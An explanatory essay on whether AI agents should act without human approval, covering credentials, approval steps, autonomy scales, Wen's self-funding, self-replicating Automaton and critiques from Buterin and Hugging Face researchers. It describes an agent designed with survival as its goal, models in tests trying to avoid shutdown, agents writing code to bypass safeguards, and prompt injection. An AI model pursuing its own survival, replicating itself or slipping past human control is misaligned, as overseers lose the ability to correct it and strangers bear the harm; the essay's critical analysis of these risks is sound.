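# Should AI agents be able to act without human permission? The arguments for and against direct access to the real world

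## What an AI agent needs before it can act

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. While a plain chatbot can explain how to book a flight, an agent can open the airline's website, fill in the form and, if someone has given it a way to pay, buy the ticket. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta offer agents, and people use them to publish software, answer email, prepare invoices and shop. Most of these agents still depend on people to approve certain actions, lend them accounts, pay for what they use and take legal responsibility for what they do.

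People disagree about whether AI agents should have direct access, meaning the ability to act on outside systems without a person approving the action or lending an account for it. Some think dependence on humans is now the main limit on what AI can do and should end, while others think it is a safety control and should stay. A third group would replace case-by-case approval with fixed limits, automated checks and records. The auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code works somewhat like this, with a second model deciding whether an action may run.

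### How a tool call works

The model inside an agent only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. The program first gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of what each one does. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which names the tool and gives details such as an email address and a message. The program checks the call against any rules the developer or user has set, and may pause to ask a person for approval. If nothing blocks the call, the program carries it out, adding any password or key the outside service requires. It then passes the service's reply back to the model as text, and the model either ends the job or makes another tool call, which can happen hundreds of times in a long job.

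The engineering blog post *The Agent Can Deploy. Credentials Were the Hard Part* (Levelbrook, 2026) describes a coding agent that publishes websites through Cloudflare, a company that hosts sites and runs network services. The agent runs one command that names a folder of files and a project. The machine already holds an account number and an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. Cloudflare's systems accept the token, take the files and publish the site. The agent has published forty-odd projects this way, with nobody clicking anything. The writer found running the command easier than deciding how much the token should allow, because almost no existing tooling accounts for the difference between an agent holding a credential and a person holding the same one.

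*How I Deploy My SaaS With an AI Agent* (Kouka, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a small software business. Kouka types a goal, such as putting an app online at a certain address, and the agent works out the commands. When a step fails, the agent reads the error message, fixes the cause and tries again. One large difference from the Levelbrook setup is that Kouka approves each command before it runs.

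### Three kinds of permission

Both agents can get into the accounts they need, but only Kouka's waits for approval. So an agent can have either access or approval without the other.

An approval step is a point at which the agent stops until a person approves or rejects a particular action. Account access means the logins, keys and payment methods the agent needs to use a particular service. Legal identity is the standing to hold property, make contracts, open accounts and be sued in one's own name. It determines who owns the results of the agent's actions and who pays if something goes wrong.

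In practice, a single approval can give an agent continuing access to an account. OpenAI's Dots, always-on assistants inside ChatGPT, have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords since December 2, 2026. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a user of the password manager 1Password picks the login, checks the web address and approves, and the AI model never sees the password. The dot then stays signed in for later visits until the session expires.

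Account access can also be mistaken for legal identity. OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up with their own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). That identity is an entry in the company's computer systems. The employer still owns the account, and a supplier with a complaint would take it to the employer.

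### One small website, four needs

Suppose a user asks an agent to launch a small website that sells a monthly guide to local hiking trails. The agent can write the pages and the code by itself. To put them online and take money, it needs four things that other parties control: a server, a domain name, a payment account and someone who can be held to the terms of service.

**The server** belongs to a hosting company. A customer normally opens an account in a browser, confirms an email address and enters a card, which gives the host someone to bill and someone to contact if the site starts sending spam. An agent with a token for an existing account can skip these steps, as Levelbrook's does. An agent without one used to get stuck. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) called the obstacle "a wall built for humans" and announced temporary accounts with which any agent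 can put a program online in seconds. Other suppliers have also opened their services to agents. *Stripe Projects Opens Cloud Infrastructure Buying To AI Agents* (Manic, 2026) reported that agents can buy cloud infrastructure through Stripe Projects, a service from the payments company Stripe. *GoDaddy unlocks email, hosting, and commerce for AI agents* (Williams, 2026) described a platform on which agents can deploy code, configure email and manage online stores.

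**The domain name** comes from a registrar, a company that sells internet addresses under contract with ICANN, the body that coordinates them. ICANN requires registrars to collect contact details for whoever holds a name, so that someone can be reached if a site causes trouble. Buying a name through an agent has become easy. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), which promotes a registrar's service, gives an example in which an assistant finds a free name, quotes $10.39 for the year plus small fees, tops up the user's balance from a stored card and buys the name after a single "yes". That "yes" approves the purchase, lets the agent spend from the user's account, and makes the user, who has a legal identity, the registered holder instead of the agent.

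**The payment account** must let the site pay its suppliers and collect money from its readers. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for purchases in November 2026. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network issues a substitute card number so that neither the agent nor the shop handles the real one. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that the company expects users to delegate more of this over time. Collecting money is harder to delegate. A firm that takes card payments for the site and pays out the proceeds usually has to verify the seller's identity, a duty known as KYC ("know your customer"). An agent can fill in the form, but the name and documents must belong to a person or a registered company.

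An agent needs **someone bound by the terms**, which no supplier can provide by improving its product. The host, the registrar and the payment firm each require a customer to accept a contract, and the hikers who subscribe need a seller who owes them a refund if the guide never arrives. An agent can tick the box to accept, but the contract binds the person or company behind it, because a contract is of little use against a party that owns nothing and that no court can order to pay. Proposals to grant agents legal personhood, discussed in a later section, would change this.

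So the user in this example could give the agent a token, a stored payment card and standing permission to act, and the agent could launch the site in an afternoon, though the site would still belong to the user.

### Where the controls came from

Approval steps are the clearest example of a safety control. The help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a web-browsing agent, lists confirmations for high-impact actions among the measures against harmful or unintended outcomes, along with a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. One danger it names is prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, file or message to make an agent follow someone other than its user. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that business agents need human approval by default for any action that changes something, though whoever builds the agent can alter that setting.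 *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules.

When an agent spends money, the user's approval also serves a purpose besides safety. The fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Such a record is useful to a shop or card company if the purchase is disputed.

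Laws requiring identity checks are much older than AI agents and were written for other purposes. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records that help investigators trace criminal money, and the Patriot Act of 2001 made them verify the identity of people who open accounts. Online shops added their own defences against stolen cards, including filters that look for automated buying. These filters cannot easily tell a thief's program from a customer's agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, warned that they may still block purchases through the wallet, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to make sure they do not block agents "inadvertently". A user could review a purchase, approve it with a fingerprint and still see it fail. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers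 ban agents deliberately, a business decision that may have little to do with safety.

The designers of login and sign-up pages mostly assumed that a customer would be a human with a browser, an inbox and a phone, because every customer was. Companies did add puzzles, such as picking out traffic lights, to keep programs out, but those programs were spam bots that opened accounts by the thousand.

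Some limits on agents are accidents of systems that were built for people. The debate over direct access usually considers only two other kinds of limit: what models cannot yet do, and what people have sensibly decided not to let them do. Limits of ability disappear as models improve, while safety controls ought to be removed only when someone judges that they are no longer needed. But a supplier can remove an accidental limit as soon as it sees business in doing so, as Cloudflare did with its temporary accounts.

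Accidental limits can still be useful. A sign-up form that delays a helpful agent also delays one that someone has set to publishing fake bank pages, whether or not the form's designer ever thought about AI. But the origin of a control does show whether anyone has weighed its benefits against its drawbacks for agents. Companies have at least tried to do this for approval steps, but probably nobody has for most login pages.

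### Five levels of autonomy

How often an agent involves its user is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds a scale on this distinction, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. By this definition, an agent that runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous even if it can use only a calculator, while an agent with dozens of tools has low autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask its user.

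The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The essay gives one imaginary agent, with the same model and tools throughout, the same research task at each level to show that the levels are a design choice. At the lowest level, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. At the highest, the user makes the request and receives a finished report. The companies do not label their products this way, so the placements in the last column are approximate.

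| Level | User's role | What the user does | Product or use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot, for suggestions during writing or coding |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | ChatGPT agent, on sites that require watch mode |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and leads | Claude Cowork and Microsoft Copilot Cowork |
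| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | OpenAI's Dots |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | No major consumer product; Levelbrook's publishing agent comes close within one narrow task |

The workplace products at level 3 could arguably be placed higher. i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker* describes Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork and ChatGPT Work as similar agents that run in the cloud, break complex tasks into steps and connect to workplace tools. How much they consult the user during a task depends a good deal on the settings.

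Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, show how one product can spread over several levels. Each dot has its own cloud computer, as does Meta's rival agent, Muse. The user can open the dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing, and the dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. A dot works towards its user's goals between conversations and looks for useful things to do when it has no task. During that unprompted work, it can read the user's apps but cannot change anything or send messages. When it has a task, any action that could touch the user's accounts or share information must first pass an automated check called auto-review. Riley recounts an example that fits the essay's description of level 4 almost exactly. An early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

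Other parts of the design match lower levels of autonomy. Xcelcor, relying on OpenAI's help pages, reports that the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that since December 2 users have also had a screen where they can watch, stop or redirect a dot's tasks. Redirecting an agent in the middle of a job involves the user more than level 4 requires. The same update extended Dots from the most expensive plans to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus, so many more people now have such an agent.

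Almost no agents operate at level 5. According to the essay, such agents are probably not worth their risks in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to catch them. The essay makes exceptions for closed environments and for work so complex that human intervention would make it worse. A few projects aim for level 5 anyway. The next section discusses one of them, the Automaton, an agent meant to pay for its own computing through a service called Conway.

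The word "approver" can mislead. Kouka approves every command, which is much closer supervision than level 4, where an agent makes most of its decisions without asking. The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be smaller than it looks. In the essay's example, one agent can earn money entirely by itself, and another fails to until its user clicks "approve". The essay argues that the risks are similar if the user will always click, though a company's safety test might rate the second agent as less dangerous.

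## The case for letting agents act without permission

Sigil Wen, the developer who built the Automaton, has made perhaps the bluntest case for direct access. On February 17, 2026, he announced on X that he had built an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". An accompanying essay called for a "Web 4.0", an internet whose main users would be AI agents. What's New in Publishing's *Web 4.0 Has Been Declared* (2026) explained that the essay is a thesis and that no internet standard has changed. The essay had five million views by the time Wen gave an interview two days after the announcement, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026).

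Wen's central claim, according to the crypto news site ChainCatcher, is that AI systems now lack permission more than ability. Conway Research makes the same complaint in the description published with the code of its *Automaton*: "The most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server." It also cannot register a domain or pay for the computer it runs on. In the interview, Wen pointed out that even Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, now writes code with AI. Yet a person still has to hand over a password, sign in or authorise a payment before an AI can do much with the code it writes.

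### The argument in five steps

Wen has not laid this out as a formal argument, but the essay, the code's description and the interview add up to one:

1. AI models can already do work that people would pay for.
2. What stops them is mostly a set of controls, such as login pages and card forms, that companies designed for human customers.
3. Work that has to wait for a person gets done late or not at all.
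4. An agent that pays its own costs will have to do useful work, because otherwise it runs out of money and stops.
5. Autonomous agents are coming whatever anyone decides, and building them in public is safer than letting them develop in private.

Wen concludes that people should give agents their own money and let them get to work.

The first two steps are factual claims, which a later section tests. The third also involves a judgment about whether waiting for approval is a loss. Approval can delay work, as when an invoice that a tester's dot had prepared went unsent until he approved it. But whether the delay was a loss depends on what the approval achieved. Someone who thinks approval catches serious mistakes can accept that it slows the work and still consider the delay worthwhile.

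Step 4 combines the prediction that agents which earn nothing will stop with the value judgement that whatever someone will pay for is worth doing. Step 5 combines two forecasts with the judgement that people should accept some danger now in order to learn from it. Conway Research also calls its agents "sovereign", which arguably adds the value judgement that independence is good for its own sake. The argument doesn't need that judgement, because a person might want an agent to run unsupervised simply to get more done.

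The first three steps support giving an agent a token, a stored card and standing permission while a person still owns everything, which is roughly how Levelbrook's publishing agent works. Only steps 4 and 5 support an agent with no human operator, such as the Automaton. Someone can therefore agree with Wen about login pages and reject the rest without contradiction, and much of the payments industry seems to hold roughly that position. The blurb for Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes agents as "already economic actors", but ones that buy on behalf of customers.

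Another argument rests on the interests of people rather than agents. The crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi, interviewed in Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), expects large companies to sell cautious agents that stop for approval, while hobbyists and small businesses run open-source agents that pay one another in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Most people who use stablecoins live outside the United States, Qureshi said, and many of them face different risks and deal in different sums from an American with a credit card. If he is right, an approval system built around American cardholders will suit some people much better than others.

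### How an automaton works

The Automaton is a free program that anyone can download and run. Each running copy is an automaton.

When a person starts an automaton, a setup program generates a wallet for it on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. The wallet consists of two cryptographic keys. The public key determines the address for receiving money, and the secret key signs payments. Generating the keys takes only arithmetic, so no bank has to check anyone's identity. The automaton then signs a message with its secret key to prove that it controls the wallet, and receives an API key for Conway Cloud, the service that rents it a server and access to AI models. After these steps, the person enters a name, a first instruction (the "genesis prompt") and their own wallet address, and the setup program starts the automaton.

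From then on it runs in a loop. At each turn the program gives the model the automaton's identity, balance and history so far, and the model picks a tool call. The tools let it run commands on its server, edit files, put a website online, register a domain or move money on the blockchain. A scheduler, the "heartbeat", checks the automaton's health and credit even while the main loop sleeps.

The automaton pays through x402, a payment protocol that Erik Reppel created at the crypto exchange Coinbase. Talking Tokens' *What You Need To Know About x402 And How It Impacts Payments* (2026) traces the name to code 402, "payment required", which the web's designers set aside and then left unused for decades. To buy an hour on a server, an automaton sends a request, and the seller's computer replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The automaton sends the request again with a signed stablecoin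 payment for that amount. The seller's computer checks the payment and supplies the server, without anyone opening an account or typing in a card number.

*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out that x402, wallets for agents and the heartbeat already existed. Wen's contribution was to connect them under the single rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

Crypto lacks identity checks, and Qureshi argued that it also suits this design because models can easily read the features that frighten people, such as long addresses and contracts written in code. A program that holds money does exactly what its code specifies, whereas the outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on which judge gets the case. But according to the same interview, when Qureshi's own firm buys tokens through a contract in code, it also signs an ordinary legal contract in case something goes wrong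 with the code.

Each automaton also registers itself under ERC-8004, a standard for identifying agents on a blockchain. Other agents can look up the entry and check that a message comes from the wallet it names. The entry distinguishes one automaton from another but gives it no legal identity. A customer who never gets what they paid for can see which wallet took the money but may not know whom to sue.

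An automaton's balance determines how capable a model it can use. Conway Research defines four survival tiers. In the "normal" tier, the automaton uses one of the best models available. In "low_compute", it switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops nonessential tasks. In "critical", it uses the model as little as possible and looks for income. When the balance reaches zero, the automaton is "dead" and the program stops.

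While running, an automaton can rewrite its own source code, install tools and change its schedule. The software logs each modification, keeps the earlier versions and limits how fast the changes can come, and the creator has the right to inspect all of them. An automaton that does well can also copy itself: it rents another server, puts money in a new wallet, writes a genesis prompt and starts the copy, which then has to earn its own living. (A later section takes up what happens if such copies multiply.)

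Every copy inherits a constitution of three laws, listed in order of priority. Law I prohibits physical, financial or psychological harm to people, along with fraud, malicious code and breaking into other systems. When an automaton is unsure whether an action would cause harm, it must not act. Law II requires it to earn its existence through honest work and to "accept death rather than violate Law One". Under Law III, it must never deceive anyone about what it is or does, but it owes strangers no obedience and should guard its reasoning and prompt against manipulation.

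### Would the market discipline agents?

Conway Research writes that "there is no free existence," and Wen made the same point in the interview. Computing power is finite and costs money, so an agent has to bring in revenue to keep running. Wen expects most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with startups.

This discipline is real but limited. Always-on agents can run up large bills overnight, as Christopher says of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent whose owners pay for every check it makes. An automaton can lose only what is in its wallet, and a useless one shuts down even if nobody notices it is useless. But an owner can set a hard budget without making the agent independent. Six days before Wen's announcement, Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) introduced payment tools for agents, including a credential that only allows payments and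 that the owner can use to restrict spending.

The harder question is how an agent would earn money, and Qureshi is sceptical that it could. An automaton that offers to work for hire runs on a model that its customers can rent themselves, so it is really reselling computing power and can't charge more than the model's maker does. Trading looks no better, he argued, because if an ordinary model could make money on the prediction market Polymarket, a trading firm like Jane Street would already be running five thousand copies on faster connections. The remaining option is to start a business, but he thinks models are terrible at coming up with business ideas, because thousands of copies with the same training will come up with the same ones.

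Qureshi believes that independent agents have an edge in crime. They work around the clock, write good code, and can't be jailed. A scam that is too risky for a person might be worth running for a program that can lose only the money in its account.

A defender of Wen might doubt some of this, since many software companies make a living by adding something to a rented model, and some markets are too small to interest Jane Street. Qureshi allowed that an automaton could work if its creator gave it an unusual idea to start from. But the useful idea would then come from a person, which weakens the project's claim that it doesn't need one.

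The point about crime is more damaging because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. An agent in a market suffers for its own losses, but not for harm to others unless the victims find out and can respond. Human traders face courts and a damaged reputation as well as bankruptcy. ERC-8004 could help with reputation if buyers refused to deal with wallets without a track record. Otherwise an automaton that has cheated its customers can generate another wallet and start again.

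Wen also predicts that the cost of running an autonomous agent will fall towards zero, and that agents will therefore come to outnumber people. This forecast undercuts this part of the argument, because an agent that costs almost nothing to run hardly needs to earn anything. One gullible customer or one generous donation could fund it for months. Competition for the best models might keep up some of the pressure to earn, though an agent could also settle for a worse model.

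Even an honest agent economy could end up doing little for people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post he labelled speculative, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined economic activity drifting away from human control until it had no relation to people. This could begin innocently. In the interview with Qureshi, one of the hosts suggested launching an automaton to build crypto tools for other agents and charge them a fee through x402. None of its customers would be human, even if every sale were voluntary and every customer satisfied. Law II allows this, since it counts value created for "other agents" as well as for people.

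### Is it coming anyway, and is it safer in the open?

A lot of evidence has emerged since February that agents will be able to pay for things without a person clicking a button. Visa and Mastercard are founding members of the foundation behind x402, and Cloudflare supports the protocol for agents that buy tools and content. It is much less clear that these companies want agents to have no owner, since a card network can welcome purchases by agents and still insist on knowing who owns the agents.

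Some people do want to go further. In September 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted about an email from an AI agent that described itself as about twelve days old and was looking for freelance work to pay for its use of a model. Bronsdon then commissioned an article from the agent, and *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) connects it with iLands, a service where people set up agents to run independently and take commissions. So Wen is right that others would build such agents if he didn't, but this doesn't show that they will become common, or that one more developer makes no difference to how soon they do.

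According to TBPN Digest, Wen acknowledges that agents might waste their owners' funds or exploit online platforms' schemes for paying for content on a large scale. Wen argues for openness because, if such things are going to happen, it is better that they happen where a community can watch and respond. Security researchers make a similar case for publishing software, and it has some force here because anyone can read the Automaton's code, point out a flaw and propose a repair while the agents are still fairly weak.

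But the public code is only a template. Running automatons have their own prompts and, after a while, their own modified code. Wen was deliberately vague in the interview about which strategies were making money, because an agent with a profitable method has no more reason to advertise it than a human trader does. Outsiders can see payments between wallets on a public blockchain, but usually not the reasons for them. For the community to learn from these agents, creators would have to publish the agents' logs, including the embarrassing ones. Wen could require that of anyone who uses Conway Cloud, and it would improve safety more than publishing the code.

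### Buterin's reply

Two days after the announcement, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces part of his post. Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", by which he seems to have meant the time and number of steps between an AI's action and a person's chance to correct it. That distance is much longer for an agent that earns and spends for weeks, rewrites its own code and launches copies than for one that asks before each payment.

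Buterin thought the harm had already begun in a mild form, with agents "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". He worried more that once AI becomes powerful enough to be truly dangerous, long feedback distances will raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. He answered the claim that autonomy is coming anyway by arguing that the task of this era is to choose the direction of AI progress, and that speeding it up does not help with that. This seems logically right, because the fact that something will happen eventually is a poor reason to hurry it, especially if the time in between could be used to make it safer.

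His other complaint was that the sovereign agents are not very sovereign. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that an agent can hold its own wallet and still depend on a central company for its model. The Automaton fits that description. Conway Research lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 among the models on offer, and any of those companies could refuse to serve it. The agents also depended on Wen to pay for their servers. He said that he was loading $1,000 of credit at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his own credit cards trying to keep up.

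These two complaints are in tension. Dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic weakens the manifesto's case, but if a company can cut off an automaton's model, people can still correct it, which makes irreversible harm less likely. This dependence may not last, because the same list includes Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. An automaton that used it on rented hardware would not need any AI company's continued consent.

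For Buterin, all this was a misuse of Ethereum. "The point of ethereum is to set us free," he wrote, and "us" meant people.

Wen's defenders can fairly reply that customers are still people, so their decisions to pay an automaton or not are a form of human feedback. This feedback may even be better informed than the approval of an owner who has stopped reading what he approves. But a customer judges only what he buys. He can tell that an article is dull, but he has no way of knowing that the agent sent ten thousand unwanted emails to find him.

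### Survival as the goal

Christopher raised a different worry, about the Automaton's purpose. Most agents have a task and need to stay on only to finish it. Conway Research made survival the Automaton's goal and didn't specify a task. Christopher found that "somewhat concerning", given how far some models have gone in tests to avoid being shut down. Conway Research has in effect designed the Automaton to have a tendency that safety researchers try to remove.

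One answer is that the word "survival" makes a budget sound more sinister than it is. When the balance reaches zero, ordinary software stops the loop, regardless of the model's output. Small businesses also have to earn more than they spend, and people don't consider a bakery dangerous for that reason. The comparison has some merit, but an automaton has been told that it ceases to exist when its balance reaches zero, while a baker who is going broke can close the shop and find a job. He also has other things to live for, and he would go to prison if he robbed his customers.

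Conway Research's answer is the constitution, which puts avoiding harm ahead of the agent's survival. How reassuring that is depends on whether the constitution's laws work.

The software developer Nader Dabit defended the project on other grounds. As Christopher paraphrases him, crypto has always been about experiment, and the people who moved it forward mostly did so by releasing something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. This is a good argument against requiring Wen to prove in advance that the idea is useful, but it is less helpful in deciding who should bear the risk. Early crypto experiments mostly endangered the money of people who chose to take part, whereas an agent that has to find customers will sooner or later write to people who made no such choice. Shevlin had not asked for that email, and he described it as only the latest.

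Christopher's position is between Dabit's and Buterin's. He wants more experiments like this one, but in controlled settings, and suggests that Ethereum's developers build a sandbox for them, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. This would test whether a survival goal makes models behave badly, but would reveal little about whether they can earn money honestly, because their customers would be outside the sandbox.

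### Can three written laws do the job?

No operator approves the agent's actions, and the market can't respond to hidden harm, so the constitution is the main thing in the design that keeps the agent from using any means necessary to earn a living.

Written rules probably do some good. Current models follow clear written instructions most of the time, so an automaton given the rule "never defraud" is likely to behave better than one told only to make money. Ranking the rules also helps, because it settles in advance which takes priority when honesty and income conflict.

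Still, the constitution's laws are written instructions, so they work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them. A spending limit enforced by the wallet would block a payment even if the model had misunderstood the limit. Conway Research calls the laws immutable because the software does not let an automaton edit the file that contains them. That restriction protects the wording, provided it holds against an agent that can run commands on the same machine, but the model can still break a law without editing the file.

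An automaton can also interpret Law I in its own favor. Wen says some automatons have looked for profits on Polymarket, where the winner of a bet takes the loser's money. If that counts as financial harm, Law I rules out one of the main strategies automatons have tried. If it doesn't, because the loser agreed to the bet, the same reasoning might allow an automaton to sell a worthless token to a willing buyer. Courts try not to let a party judge its own case, but an automaton decides this question for itself, and its survival may depend on the answer.

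The survival tiers make this worse because the automaton switches to a cheaper model as money runs out. That model will generally be a worse judge of hard cases, and the automaton will be relying on it when the incentive to cheat is strongest. Conway Research's summary of the "critical" tier describes the automaton as "seeking any path to revenue", which is hard to reconcile with a law permitting only honest work.

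The creator's right to audit an automaton is the only part of the constitution that provides for human oversight. Audits could matter a great deal if creators did them, but they happen after the money has moved, and someone who launched an automaton because it needed no supervision may not regularly read its logs. It is also unclear who audits a copy, since its "creator" could be the person who started the first automaton or the automaton that wrote the copy's prompt. Outsiders have no right to inspect anything, and under Law III an automaton might even treat a cheated customer's questions as attempted manipulation.

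The laws in the constitution are also optional, because Conway Research released the Automaton under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. Someone who wants an automaton that runs scams can delete its constitution, keep its wallet, payment system and ability to copy itself, and look for a hosting company that doesn't check what its customers run.

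## The case for keeping human permission

A year before Wen announced the Automaton, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for anyone to download, argued against building agents of that kind. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) accept that agents under some human control may do more good than harm, but they object to people giving up all control.

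The Knight essay's scale is based on how often an agent involves its user, while the Hugging Face scale is based on how much of the program's behaviour a developer has fixed in advance. The last column of this table applies the Hugging Face scale to the hiking guide.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control | On the hiking site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does | The model writes a trail description and the program displays it |
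| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | How each path works | The model sorts emails into refunds and trail questions |
| Tool call | How to use a function, including the details to fill in | Which functions run | The model picks the trail and date for a weather lookup |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model keeps using its tools until the month's guide is finished |
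| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, in the authors' view | The model writes and runs a program that collects trail closures |

Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted these under fourteen values and reasoned about how each value would fare as the model controlled more of the program. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility (an agent's ability to work with many other systems), they concluded the risk grows with each level of autonomy. For example, an agent connected to a bank account can shop easily but can also empty the account. For efficiency, relevance and assistiveness, the benefits grow along with the risks. False statements are a risk at every level because they come from the underlying model, but they do more damage when an agent acts on them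 over many steps.

Nobody counted accidents at each level, so the claim that risk rises as users give up control rests on plausible mechanisms. One of the better ones is that abilities that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Mitchell gave an example in the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Some people use agents to summarise their email, and others use them to post on social media. An agent that did both could publish something a friend had written in confidence, mixed with details the model had made up.

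The claim is probably true of the worst an agent could do, but it is less obviously true of the average result, since the paper notes that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent. A tired shop owner may well delete the wrong folder more often than an agent would.

### From rising risk to a ban

Even if risk rises at every level of autonomy, agents at the last level could still be worth building. The risk of a crash rises with a car's speed, but the sensible speed depends on what the trip is worth and how steeply the risk climbs. To rule out the last level, Mitchell and colleagues need to show either that it brings no extra benefit or that the risk jumps when an agent reaches it.

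"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This half of its argument is weak, because its own appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit of the top level of autonomy, and plenty of businesses would pay for that.

The argument that risk jumps when a model can write its own code is more persuasive. At the lower levels, the developer decides which functions exist, so a developer who worries about leaks can leave out any function that contacts strangers. A model that writes its own code can write the missing function. It might also write code that bypasses a safeguard, and people would then lose the means of correcting mistakes just as mistakes became more likely. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, describes agents that run code beyond the developer's options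 as able "to override all human control".

Writing code doesn't by itself give an agent access to anything. The program still needs a token to publish a site and a card to pay for it, and the operating system it runs on can block it from opening a file or a connection. Whether the agent can override its limits depends on whether it has access to the controls that enforce them.

### Do coding agents already cross the line?

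Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as those "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Their table leaves out the last three words, and without them nearly every coding agent of 2026 is fully autonomous. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers had been automating his own work with such agents for eight months when he published *Use agents or be left behind* in January 2026. Levelbrook's publishing agent also counts as fully autonomous under the shorter definition, and so does Kouka's, even though Kouka approves every command. Hugging Face itself distributes software for building agents that write their actions as code.

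If the conclusion forbids all of these, developers have been ignoring it on a huge scale, and its defenders have to explain why Kouka should stop. That seems hard to do, since he can refuse any command he dislikes.

Restoring the last three words exempts most coding agents from the ban. The sample command in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* for having an agent plan a trip to Japan names the code packages and the single tool the agent is to use. Mitchell took this position in the podcast, saying that an agent can be fully autonomous and still work in a sandbox, and that the highest risk comes from an agent with no secure environment and no fixed functions.

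This makes the conclusion more plausible and much narrower. It would count against an automaton that can rewrite its own code and move to another server. Developers of ordinary coding agents would have to build secure sandboxes, which is difficult. Mitchell warned that current ones are not "bulletproof". For instance, models sometimes try to use code that doesn't exist, and attackers have responded by publishing malicious code under the invented names.

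Read this way, the paper is a good argument for boundaries that people set and an agent cannot move, but it offers little reason to also require human approval for each action within them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Asking first makes most sense when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent is about to delete a folder of customer records. One such deletion in a thousand is a mistake, each mistake costs $50,000, and a person who checks would catch half of them. Each check then saves $25 on average (1/1,000 × 1/2 × $50,000), which is well worth a minute of someone's time. But if the company can restore the folder from a backup for $20, the same check saves one cent, so it would be odd to treat the two deletions alike.

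Whether a mistake can be undone depends more on the action than on the kind of agent that takes it. Mitchell and colleagues link it to the agent's level of autonomy. In their account, people can reverse a router's mistakes, a multi-step agent's errors compound and become harder to find, and a fully autonomous agent can act on an invented scenario with no possibility of correction. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because a simple tool call can send an email that nobody can recall, while a coding agent can spend all day on a copy of a program that its owner then throws away.

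The paper's conclusion gives an example of a mistake that could have been about as irreversible as any. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

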